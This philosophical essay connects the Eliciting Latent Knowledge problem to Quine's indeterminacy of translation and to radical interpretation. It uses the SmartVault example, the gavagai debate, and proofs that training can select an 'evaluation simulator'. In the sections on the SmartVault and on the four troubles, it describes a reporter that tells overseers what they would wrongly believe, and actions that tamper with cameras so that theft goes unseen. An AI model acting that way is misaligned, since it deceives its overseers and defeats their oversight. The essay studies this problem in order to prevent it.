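# Indeterminacy of translation, radical interpretation and the elicitation of machine knowledge

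## What would it be to translate a machine's knowledge into human sentences?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including when humans cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping AI systems in line with human intent. According to ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty is learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

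Philosophers had worked on a closely related problem for decades. In 1960 W. V. O. Quine argued that two translations of a foreign language can both fit everything its speakers do and still disagree, and that no fact determines which is correct. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a stranger believes and means without knowing either in advance. ELK seems to require a correct translation from a machine's internal states into human sentences, so it matters whether such a translation exists and whether there is only one.

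### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues build the problem around the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from theft. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI controls them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The AI considers many such sequences. People, or a second model trained on their judgments, evaluate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

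People are judging a video, but they care about what happens in the room. Some action sequences that end with a diamond on the screen keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. Many are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner cannot tell the good ones from the bad by inspecting them. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues choose not to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system may defeat any set of sensors, and partly because they think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

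Yet the predictor must in some sense have the missing information. If a robber is going to rig the camera to show a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts what the screen will show, then its computation must take the rigging into account somewhere. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "know", but one of their informal tests is whether some feature of the computation reliably varies with the fact in question, and whether the forecasts are good because of that correlation.

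They propose attaching a second component, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without needing to understand how the theft would have worked.

A neural network's internal computation consists of activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for a given input. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes what a system is currently judging, which its activations would encode, from its standing beliefs, which would be stored in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. The owner's question about the diamond concerns the current situation, so the reporter has to work from activations. The reporter is in effect a rule that maps internal states to human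 sentences.

### Two networks of variables

To describe what a good reporter would do, Christiano and colleagues need some picture of how the predictor reasons, and they choose a simple one, the Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that run from each variable to the ones that depend on it. For every node the net specifies how probable each value is, given the values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows into it. These pieces multiply together into a probability for any complete state of affairs:

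$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

Some nodes may be high-level ("Is the diamond in the room?") and others very low-level ("What is the voltage on this wire?"). The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the probabilities of everything else, and uses these to predict the second part of the video. The humans who label the training data also have a Bayes net, but with different nodes. They observe the whole video and the action sequence, infer the rest, and answer using the nodes relevant to the question.

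Nobody expects a real network to be this tidy. Christiano and colleagues defend the simplification because they want a training strategy that succeeds however the predictor works, so any possible predictor on which a strategy fails counts against that strategy. They also doubt that it would be easier to get honest answers from a messier predictor.

In this picture, translation has a fairly clear meaning: each node in the human net should be some function of nodes in the predictor's net. Suppose the human has a node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such node, but it has one for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. It is easy to write a function that searches these positions for the diamond and returns whichever of the human's three values covers that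 spot. A reporter that fills in all the human nodes this way, and then answers from them, is a direct translator.

An appendix works through a case in which the two nets have even less in common. The world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Its human inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they explain what they see by talking about objects, one of which has size five and drifts diagonally. The predictor tracks cells and has no objects in its net. A direct translator can clearly still answer the question "Is there one of those objects here at step 30?" It should look up the cell pattern that makes up the object and add the probabilities of all the grid histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. So a concept can be missing from the predictor's net and still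 have a good translation, provided that something in the net constitutes the thing the concept is about.

### Two reporters, one training record

The human simulator is the rival to the direct translator. This reporter takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast from the predictor. It then runs the human's own inference on them and reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Christiano and colleagues contrast what the human should believe with what the human would believe.

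The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares how the direct translator and the human simulator answer the question of whether the diamond is on the pedestal. When the forecast video shows a diamond and the diamond is there, both answer yes. They differ in the case that matters, when the video shows a diamond but the pedestal is empty. The direct translator then answers no, while the human simulator still answers yes.

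Only the empty pedestal could distinguish the two reporters in training, but training leaves that case out. People can give reliable answers only about scenes they understand, so the obvious approach is to collect scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant. A person's beliefs about all of those scenes would be correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, the score for error that training tries to lower. Adding scenes with hidden tampering makes matters worse if the person labelling them writes "yes", because the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator's correct answer is scored as an error.

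Better training data rules out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Suppose that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the data. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred weaknesses in the camera software that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's answer now contradicts the operator's label. But a reporter that simulates a more diligent human, one who checks all hundred, passes every test the operator can set, and goes wrong only when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. The same problem arises if AI assistants first teach the humans as much as the budget allows, because the bad reporter then simulates the best-informed human available.

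Researchers still use this pair of terms beyond the SmartVault example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under graded levels of oversight, uses them to explain ELK. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) widen the second term to "evaluation simulator", since the mechanism that marks the answers need not be a person.

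### Is there one correct mapping?

All of this assumes that the direct translator has a right answer to give, and hence that there is a right mapping from internal states to sentences. There plainly is one in the diamond and Game of Life examples. For an arbitrary predictor, Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what such mappings should be, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net forecasts well because it somehow corresponds to reality, that the human's net does too, and that direct translation should chain the two correspondences together.

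That hope is reasonable, but it relies on a notion of correspondence that nobody has spelled out. *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that connects ELK to the philosophy of language, argues that a system that learns only to forecast its own observations develops what is in effect a private language for them, much as a person might describe a room entirely in terms of "left" and "right". People avoid this problem by sharing words that do not depend on where anyone is standing, such as "west" and "east". We do not yet share a vocabulary with a predictor, and the essay says it is unclear what it would even mean to translate the predictor's beliefs into another agent's terms.

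The precedent is Quine's thought experiment of radical translation. A linguist arrives among speakers of an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, hears a word whenever a rabbit runs past, and has to compile a translation manual from what people say and when they say it. In ELK, the predictor corresponds to the speakers, the reporter to the manual, and the labelled training answers to the linguist's field notes. Chalmers traces a line from Quine through Davidson and David Lewis to present-day work on reading AI systems. *Concept Alignment* (2024) takes from Quine the warning that an AI's fluent English does not show that its words carry human concepts. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) instead likens the deep learning system to the translator, who has to guess the best interpretation from context. Quine's linguist sees only behaviour, while engineers can record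 every activation, and how much that extra access helps is one of the main disagreements among Quine's successors.

### Four troubles

A reporter whose answers nobody can vouch for may have any of four kinds of problem, which are easy to confuse but have different remedies.

The available evidence may underdetermine the right mapping, meaning that several hypotheses fit the evidence, though one of them may still be true. The labelled videos fit both the direct translator and the human simulator, but only the direct translator would report an empty pedestal. Friedl and colleagues give a programming example in which a model learns from code samples that an engineer has marked as correct or faulty. Even if every mark is accurate, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's judgment. Further evidence could settle which, such as a sample with a fault too subtle for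 that engineer but known to someone else. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic face the same problem when they train a model to put activations into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot check an explanation directly and have to score it by an indirect test.

Training may select a wrong mapping even if someone could have identified the right one. If a fake diamond fools a labeller, the labeller writes "yes", and training then favours the reporter that repeats the error. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will be an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent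 between equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It establishes only a risk, since the theorem is worded with "may", and it applies only to strategies that have no other basis for preferring one capable agent to another. It might not apply to a strategy that penalised some reporters for their complexity or used information about the internals. The theorem does rule out a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone.

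Sometimes the right mapping exists but takes too much computation to use. If the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes, answering even a simple question about the diamond may mean consulting many of them. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than the system would have used anyway, because developers under competitive pressure will not adopt a much slower one. Finding the mapping may also take too much computation. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the centre's executive director describes its current programme as a bet that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it, and puts the odds at less than even. Computation is already a constraint on a small scale. Anthropic's translator generates hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that language models work in, for every activation it reads, which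 makes it impractical to run over every token of a long transcript.

Finally, translation may be indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes one of the rival mappings right and the others wrong. Suppose that over many years a thief replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time, and the owner asks whether the diamond is still there. One mapping ties "the diamond" to the stone that has sat on the pedestal throughout, and another ties it to the original atoms. The two mappings give opposite answers, and the predictor, which has tracked every atom, has no further information that would decide between them. This is a mild case, because it arises from an English phrase that nobody ever made precise enough for such a theft. Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside to concentrate on ones with unambiguous answers. Quine made the much stronger claim that rival translations are equally good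 for ordinary words in ordinary use.

Friedl and colleagues exclude this last problem from their proofs by assumption. In their framework the agent and its developers share one set of variables, and every question picks out exactly one of them, so there is always an honest answer, namely the value the agent considers most probable. They acknowledge this limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. Their impossibility theorem is therefore a result about selection, and it would hold even if Quine were wrong. If Quine was right and his argument carries over to machines, then for at least some questions there is no honest answer for better labels, more efficient computation or cleverer training to elicit, and how many such questions there are depends on how strong his argument is.

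## Why did Quine think rival translations could both be right?

Quine held that the facts about what a sentence means go no further than the facts about how people use it. A translation manual is then right if it fits all of that use, and several conflicting manuals may do so. He was arguing against a picture of language that he called the myth of a museum. In this picture, as *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) recounts, meanings are the exhibits and words are their labels, so changing languages only changes the labels. Quine denied that there are any such exhibits. If there were, at most one of two conflicting translations could put the English label on the right one.

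*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) separates the thesis's claim that conflicting translations can fit all the data from its claim that no fact decides between them. The philosopher Gareth Evans disputed the first claim, at least in Quine's best-known example, while the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher John Searle disputed the second.

### The linguist's evidence

Quine introduced radical translation in *Word and Object* (1960). *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (Quine, 1987) covered the same material more briefly after 25 years of criticism. Most of what a linguist hears when translating an unknown language is of little use at first, because people seldom talk about what is in front of them. A remark anyone could predict from the surroundings would be uninformative. So the linguist starts with the exceptions, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit".

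A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" or "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. To get much further, the linguist has to ask questions as well as listen. Suppose the language also has sentences that mean "Animal" and "White". If a speaker volunteers only one of the three sentences on each occasion, the sentences will seem to exclude each other. The linguist has to ask whether the speaker would also have accepted "Animal" when the rabbit appeared.

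To ask questions, the linguist must be able to recognise yes and no. Quine imagines that the answers are usually "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist repeats the speaker's remarks back to them. If they usually respond "Evet", it probably means "yes", because people generally agree with what they have just said. If this guess is wrong, the later work will go badly and the linguist can start again.

Quine then defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence. A stimulation *s*, such as a pattern of light reaching the eye over a few seconds, belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence *S* if the following holds for some other stimulation *s′*. Given *s′* and asked *S*, the speaker would dissent; given *s* straight afterwards and asked again, the speaker would assent. The change of answer shows that *s* prompted the assent. Without this condition, someone who knew that a neighbour was away tracking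 a giraffe would assent to a sentence about it all day, and everything they saw that day would count as part of its meaning. The negative stimulus meaning reverses the two answers, and the full stimulus meaning is the pair:

$$\mathrm{SM}(S) = \big(\{s : s \text{ would prompt assent to } S\},\ \{s : s \text{ would prompt dissent from } S\}\big)$$

Quine defines stimulus meaning in terms of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good counterfeit rabbit would prompt the same assent. In his terms, the human simulator is a reporter that exactly reproduces the SmartVault labellers' stimulus meaning for "The diamond is there".

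Even for "Gavagai" the match with "Rabbit" is only approximate. Quine supposes that a local fly, unknown to the linguist, hovers around rabbits. Local people who glimpse something in the grass with the fly above it will assent to "Gavagai?" when the linguist would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine thinks no experiment could distinguish whether the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or just something everyone there knows about rabbits, and that there is no real distinction to find. The linguist accepts the discrepancy and chooses the translation that fits best overall.

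The stimulus meaning of other sentences varies much more between speakers. Whether an English speaker assents to "Bachelor?" on seeing a face, for example, depends on what they know about the person. Quine calls a sentence observational to the extent that its stimulus meaning is the same for everyone in the community. "Red" is near the top of this scale and "Bachelor" is near the bottom. The stimulus meaning of an observation sentence is close to what people ordinarily call its meaning, and the linguist can translate it with no more uncertainty than any other generalisation from samples.

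The linguist can also translate some logical words from assent and dissent alone. A construction expresses negation if it turns every short sentence that a speaker accepts into one that the speaker rejects, and vice versa. It expresses "and" if speakers accept the compound exactly when they accept both parts. The linguist can also find sentences that people accept whatever they have just seen, and check whether two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker.

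### Cutting sentences into words

That leaves most of the language untranslated. To translate the rest, the linguist cuts the recorded utterances into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a dictionary and grammar, which yield an English translation for each of the infinitely many sentences speakers could produce. The hypotheses have to agree with the existing translations of observation sentences and logical words. They should also turn sentences that all speakers accept unconditionally into English sentences of the same kind.

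The linguist can relax even these requirements. Suppose the simplest dictionary translates some unshakeable local conviction as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". No English speaker holds that conviction, so the linguist will look for another dictionary, but might keep this one if the alternatives were far more complicated. Quine doubts that anyone could state a rule for such trade-offs, because nothing determines how much strangeness in people's beliefs the linguist should accept to make their grammar less strange.

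A linguist can test a translation manual only against what people do. Smooth conversation and successful bargaining count in favour of the manual, and puzzled looks count against it. Quine's thesis of indeterminacy is that two linguists could write manuals that predict exactly the same behaviour but translate some sentences so differently that each would reject the other's translations. *Word and Object* also states the thesis for a single language. The sentences of one person's language could be paired off so that swapping each for its partner left all the person's dispositions to speak unchanged, although many of the paired sentences were not even loosely equivalent. Quine adds that the more directly a sentence depends on present stimulation, the less its partner can differ from it.

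### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

In his example, Quine takes the translation of the sentence "Gavagai" as settled and asks what the word "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage, so the same stimulations prompt assent whichever of these the word applies to. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it.

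The linguist could next ask which gavagai are the same and how many there are, but only after translating the local words for "same" and "one", and those translations are analytical hypotheses too. If the two words are "tovu" and "ket", three manuals might translate them as follows.

| "gavagai" | "tovu", as in "Is this gavagai tovu that one?" | "ket", as in "Are there ket gavagai here?" |
|---|---|---|
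| rabbit | is the same as | one in number |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same animal as | belonging to one animal |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | belonging to one animal's life |

Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks whether this gavagai is tovu that one, and hears yes. This rules out the second manual, on which gavagai are rabbit parts, only if "tovu" means "is the same as". The second manual translates "tovu" as "is part of the same animal as", which is true of the ear and the foot. The linguist next points to a rabbit at dawn and to the same rabbit at dusk, and again hears yes. The third manual fits this answer too, because it translates "tovu" as "is a stage of the same animal as". When the linguist points to two different rabbits, the answer is no on all three manuals.

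Tests that use counting have the same problem. When one rabbit is in view, people agree that there are ket gavagai. If "ket" meant "one in number", this would count against translating "gavagai" as rabbit parts, since a rabbit has many parts. But in the second manual, the sentence means that the parts here belong to one animal. When two rabbits are in view, people deny that there are ket gavagai, which is consistent with all three manuals. Each test assumes a translation of the word used to run it, so a linguist who changes that translation can keep any of the three translations of "gavagai".

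### Does the grammar of "white rabbit" settle it?

Evans replied in 1975 that such adjustments fail once words combine. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, presents this objection as a trilemma for the manual that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part". People assent to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. A defender of the manual must therefore explain what their word for "white" applies to if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts.

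The word for "white" might apply to all white things. Then the brown rabbit's white foot is a white gavagai, and people should have assented. It might apply to all parts of white rabbits, which works for rabbits but not for white houses. Or it might apply to all parts of white things, which also works for houses. But the white foot is a white thing and a part of itself, so people should again have assented when shown the brown rabbit.

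Jerry Fodor added a similar case in 1993. If a thing counts as part of itself, a rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear. So if the nouns "rabbit" and "ear" apply to undetached parts, something should be both a rabbit and an ear, which nobody believes.

A determined linguist can repair the manual by translating a word differently in different contexts, which Quine allowed. The manual could translate "white" together with a noun as "part of a white such-and-such", which gives "part of a white rabbit" or "part of a white house". It could translate "a gavagai and an ear" as "part of something that is both a rabbit and an ear", and nothing is both. But each repair makes the manual longer and brings back whole rabbits, which the word was supposed not to apply to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*,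 Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway have defended Quine by arguing that some alternative translation, however unnatural, will always survive.

Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" is easier to defend. Evans's objection to it concerned tense. If a rabbit ran yesterday and sits still today, today's stage never ran, so "That gavagai was running" seems false of it. But the metaphysicians Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley think English itself works this way. They hold that ordinary lasting objects are stages, which persist by having counterparts at other times. On that view, today's stage "was running" because an earlier counterpart of it ran. Williams finds existing rebuttals of Evans's specific arguments about tense convincing, and gives a detailed semantics for a fragment of English in which "rabbit" applies to stages.

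Evans therefore succeeds against crude word-for-word substitution and makes the parts manual look contrived, but he conceded in his last paragraph that he had not ruled out every deviant scheme. His examples rely on the principle that a theory of a language should be simple, from which he inferred that words apply to things whose boundaries speakers notice. Quine agreed that linguists follow such rules. They would naturally match a short word to "rabbit" and a long one to "rabbit part". But he considered this a sensible working habit, not a law about how people speak. Evans's objection is decisive only if simplicity is a guide to some fact about what speakers mean, which needs a separate argument.

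### Words and whole sentences

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complains that readers took the rabbit example to be the basis of his doctrine and hoped to refute the doctrine by solving the example. All three manuals translate the sentence "Gavagai" equally well, since the same stimulations prompt assent to "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part". The example leaves open what one word in the sentence refers to. Quine calls this the inscrutability of terms, and philosophers now usually call it the inscrutability of reference. The indeterminacy of translation, in his stricter usage, concerns whole sentences.

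An example from Japanese shows that a word's reference can be indeterminate even when the translation of the sentence containing it is not. To say "five oxen", a speaker combines a numeral, a classifier used for animals and a noun. One can take the noun to mean "ox" and the classifier to be part of the numeral, or take the noun to be a mass term like "cattle" and the classifier to work like "head of", which gives "five head of cattle". The noun refers to something different in each analysis, but the sentence has the same translation. Proxy functions, which change what all the terms of a language refer to at once, also leave the translation of its sentences unchanged.

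The distinction matters for eliciting machine knowledge. Two mappings from a predictor's states to English give the owner the same yes or no about the diamond if they differ only in the references they assign to words, but they might give different answers if they differ in how they translate whole sentences.

Quine called his argument from reference the "argument from below". It supports the inscrutability of reference and is fairly persuasive for single words. It supports the indeterminacy of sentences only indirectly, through the hope that different translation manuals would give materially different English translations of some long sentence that contains "gavagai" and is far removed from observation. Quine thought this plausible but gave no example.

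### The argument from above

Quine's other argument starts from physics. Any sentence that could report an observation is true or false when combined with a particular place and time, whether or not anyone was there to look. Quine assumes that even all the truths of this kind together do not settle physical theory, because two theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still fit every one of them.

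A linguist translating a foreign physicist starts with the observation sentences, matching them by stimulus meaning. The linguist then needs analytical hypotheses to translate the theoretical sentences, and can test these only by checking whether the translated theory implies observation sentences that match the physicist's. Since theories A and B agree on all observations, the linguist can translate the physicist as believing either.

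Newton's mechanics provides a possible example of such a pair. Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws make the same predictions whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in it or drifts through it at a steady ten metres per second. Let A include the claim that the solar system is at rest, and B the claim that it drifts. The foreign physicist describes the solar system with some technical word. One manual translates the word as "at absolute rest". The other translates it as "drifting at ten metres per second" and adds the same drift to every other absolute velocity that the physicist mentions. The two manuals agree on every observation report and on everything the physicist says about relative motion. But on the first manual the physicist believes A, and on the second B.

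The linguist cannot settle the matter with a new experiment, because the theories predict the same result. Asking the physicist would not help either, because the answer would be in the language being translated and could be interpreted either way. Quine also ruled out appealing to brain physiology, because he thought a difference people can describe in ordinary talk of beliefs need not have a separate mechanism behind it.

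Quine accepted that such choices are not always open. If one translation were shorter and more direct than the other, simplicity could guide the choice, as it surely would in the Newtonian case. If both were hopelessly roundabout, the linguist might decide that the physicist believed neither theory. The choice would depend on which translation the linguist happened to find first only if A and B were about equally easy to attribute. Quine doubted that the question of what the physicist really believes would then have any significance.

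This argument concerns whole sentences, so it supports the conclusion that the rabbit example could not. But how far it applies depends on how much of our theory observation leaves undetermined. Someone who thinks observation leaves only the most speculative physics undetermined need accept indeterminacy only for translations of that physics. Quine thought observation also left claims about the ordinary properties of ordinary objects undetermined, but the argument takes this as a premise.

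Quine also softened the premise. In 1970 he described rival theories as contradicting each other, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he later largely gave this up. He came to treat such theories as compatible but still rivals, because no one could convert the sentences of one into those of the other. His statements of indeterminacy became weaker too. In 1960 he said that two translations of a sentence could be flatly contrary in truth value, but by 1987 he claimed only that each manual would contain some translations that users of the other would reject.

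### Is this just ordinary uncertainty?

Chomsky objected in 1968 that translation is in the same position as every other science. Any body of data fits many theories, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, and Chomsky saw no reason to draw that conclusion about meaning.

Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the difference between physics and translation. In physics, he later explained, there is a fact of the matter even if no possible observation would reveal it. A translation manual can be right or wrong only about what people say and would say. If two manuals agree on all of that, no further fact could make one right and the other wrong. Quine also made the point without relying on facts beyond all observation. Suppose we choose one complete theory of nature from among those that fit the data, and accept everything that follows from it. That settles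 the physics, but the linguist is still free to translate the foreigner as believing A or B.

The reply shows that underdetermination and indeterminacy are different claims, but it assumes that once the physics is fixed, nothing else about speakers could decide between the manuals. Critics regard this assumption as arbitrary behaviourism. As Yoes sets out their complaint, scientists accept electrons because a good theory needs them, so a theory of language should be able to accept meanings for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that Quine thinks words like "meaning" do not merit a place in an objective account of the world, though he does not dismiss them as meaningless.

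Quine accepts that his thesis follows from behaviourism and argues that a student of language has no alternative to behaviourism. He reasons that everyone learns to speak by watching others and being corrected by them, and that as long as a person's speech passes every public test, what goes on in their mind between tests makes no difference to how well they know the language. This is a good account of how people learn and judge speech, but it does not show that public behaviour is all there is to meaning. Quine credits children with an inborn sense of which stimulations resemble each other, since without one they could not generalise from examples. If children also had an inborn tendency to pick out whole objects, it might favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part" as a translation, even though their teachers never had to observe it.

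In 1986 Robert Kirk used the same gap to pose a dilemma for the argument from above, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. If the only fact that bears on translation is whether a manual matches observation sentences, and several manuals do, then translation is indeterminate regardless of physics. If other facts may bear on translation, the rivalry between A and B does not prove that there is no right answer. Kirk slightly understates what the physics contributes, because the rival theories help to show that several manuals would match, though not that other facts are irrelevant. Chomsky's objection therefore shows that Quine's step from "the evidence leaves this open" to "there is no fact here" depends on a premise about meaning that a critic may reasonably reject, though it does not prove that translation is determinate.

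### Can speakers or bilinguals settle it?

In 1987, Searle objected that if translation is indeterminate between languages, it is also indeterminate between two speakers of English, and ultimately for one speaker's own words. But people who say "rabbit", he argues, know that they mean rabbits and not rabbit stages, and they do not learn this by observing their own behaviour. He concludes that if behaviour cannot capture the difference, there is more to meaning than behaviour. Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock have also made this objection.

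Quine can accept much of this. He holds that English speakers normally translate each other by repeating the same words, so that "rabbit" means rabbit. The words "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" also have different uses within English, since people say that a rabbit lives for years and that a stage does not. But Quine denies that anything rules out reinterpreting all these words together. A speaker's sincere statement "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" does not rule it out, because a systematic reinterpretation applies to both occurrences of the word, so the statement remains true. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, also denies that the doctrine leads to paradox, although he thinks it faces another problem that Quine cannot solve.

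Searle is right that the doctrine is hard to believe in one's own case, and anyone who is certain that they grasp meanings directly has a reason to reject Quine's behaviourism. But that certainty does not show what grasping a meaning consists of, and it does not help a translator, because speakers can report what they mean only in the language the translator is trying to interpret. The owner of the SmartVault would face the same difficulty if they asked the predictor what its internal states meant, because they would need another mapping to interpret the answer.

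Yancey (2000), in *Indeterminacy and Translatability*, examines Jerrold Katz's argument that real translators, unlike Quine's linguist, can ask bilingual people whether two sentences mean the same or whether one is ambiguous. Quine had already answered this in *Word and Object*. He granted that a bilingual has a definite way of pairing sentences, and even that it exists somewhere in the nerves. But he argued that a second bilingual could speak each language exactly as the first does and still pair the sentences differently, so the two would differ only when asked to translate.

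Bilinguals provide evidence that Quine's linguist lacks at the start, and if they all agreed, their agreement would need explaining. It might reflect shared teaching and habits, or something about human minds that also fixes meaning. Katz needs the second explanation to be correct. In some cases, there are no bilinguals to ask. Yancey points out that nobody grows up speaking a dead language, and imagines non-human creatures that communicate by varying a beam of microwaves, in a language no human can learn. A predictor's activations raise a similar problem, since nobody has learned to think in them.

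### Did Quine ever find such a sentence?

Quine never produced two complete manuals that fitted all the behaviour but disagreed about an ordinary sentence, though a single such pair would have been stronger evidence than either argument. *Word and Object* explains that someone writing a rival manual for a known language would have to redo the whole translation without relying on the tradition the first manual had established. In 1987 Quine admitted that he despaired of documenting the indeterminacy of sentences, since radical translation is close to a miracle and nobody will do it twice for the same language. He still thought the indeterminacy was beyond doubt, given how little evidence a radical translator could have.

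The nearest thing to an example came from Gilbert Harman, and it concerns numbers. Mathematicians can define the natural numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann made each number the set of all smaller numbers, while Ernst Zermelo made each number the set whose only member is the number before it. Both start with the empty set as 0, and 5 then comes out as follows:

$$\text{von Neumann: } 5 = \{0, 1, 2, 3, 4\} \qquad\qquad \text{Zermelo: } 5 = \{4\}$$

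All of ordinary arithmetic is the same under both definitions, but the sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true under von Neumann's and false under Zermelo's. These two translations of number talk into set theory therefore match on everything people use numbers for, yet assign opposite truth values to a whole sentence. Harman and Quine both acknowledged the example's weakness, which is that nobody says "3 is a member of 5" outside set theory. The translations differ only on a sentence that had no meaning until someone supplied a definition.

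The Newtonian example has a similar weakness. The two manuals differ over absolute velocity, which no observation could detect, so a critic can say that the disputed sentences had little content anyway. In both cases the manuals disagree only about sentences that play no role in ordinary use. That is some evidence for indeterminacy at the edges of a language, but not in everyday talk of rabbits or diamonds. Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy in a sense comes in degrees, and thinks the degree is probably not very high. The examples fit this view, but the lack of better ones is weak evidence for it because building one would take so much labour.

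Quine's formulation also limits how far two good manuals can conflict. In *Word and Object*, two translations of a sentence may be contrary in truth value only if no stimulation would encourage assent to either. Many stimulations would prompt someone to assent to "The diamond is on the pedestal", so Quine gives the owner of the SmartVault no example of two equally good mappings that give opposite answers about the diamond, and little reason to expect any.

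## Can a mapping give true answers and still be wrong?

A mapping can answer every question correctly and still attach the words to the wrong things. Quine and the philosopher Hilary Putnam each gave a general method for building such mappings, and neither method relies on speculative physics or unfamiliar languages. The owner of the SmartVault needs answers that would stay correct in every possible situation, not only in those that someone has labelled.

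### Changing what the words refer to

Logicians call the link between words and things an interpretation. An interpretation has a domain, the set of objects under discussion. It assigns an object to each name and an extension to each predicate, the set of objects the predicate is true of. "The diamond is in the vault" is true if the object assigned to "the diamond" belongs to the extension of "is in the vault".

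Suppose the domain contains only a diamond, a camera and a robber, and the language has two predicates, "is in the vault" and "is moving". On an ordinary night, the diamond and the camera sit still in the vault while the robber paces outside. The extension of "is in the vault" is then {diamond, camera}, and the extension of "is moving" is {robber}.

A permutation sends each object in the domain to an object in the domain, and never sends two objects to the same one. Let the permutation π send the diamond to the camera, the camera to the robber, and the robber to the diamond. Applying π to everything in the interpretation makes the name "the diamond" refer to the camera, "the camera" to the robber, and "the robber" to the diamond. The extension of "is in the vault" becomes {camera, robber}, and that of "is moving" becomes {diamond}.

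| Sentence | Original interpretation | Permuted interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | Is the diamond in {diamond, camera}? | Is the camera in {camera, robber}? | True |
| The camera is in the vault | Is the camera in {diamond, camera}? | Is the robber in {camera, robber}? | True |
| The robber is in the vault | Is the robber in {diamond, camera}? | Is the diamond in {camera, robber}? | False |
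| The diamond is moving | Is the diamond in {robber}? | Is the camera in {diamond}? | False |
| The camera is moving | Is the camera in {robber}? | Is the robber in {diamond}? | False |
| The robber is moving | Is the robber in {robber}? | Is the diamond in {diamond}? | True |

The two changes always cancel out. For any name *a* and predicate *F*,

$$\mathrm{ref}(a) \in \mathrm{ext}(F) \iff \pi(\mathrm{ref}(a)) \in \{\pi(x) : x \in \mathrm{ext}(F)\}$$

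Longer sentences built with "not", "and" or "something" also keep their truth values, since those values depend only on the simpler facts in the table. Sentences that count things, such as "Exactly two things are in the vault", keep theirs because π never maps two objects to the same object.

### Quine's proxy functions

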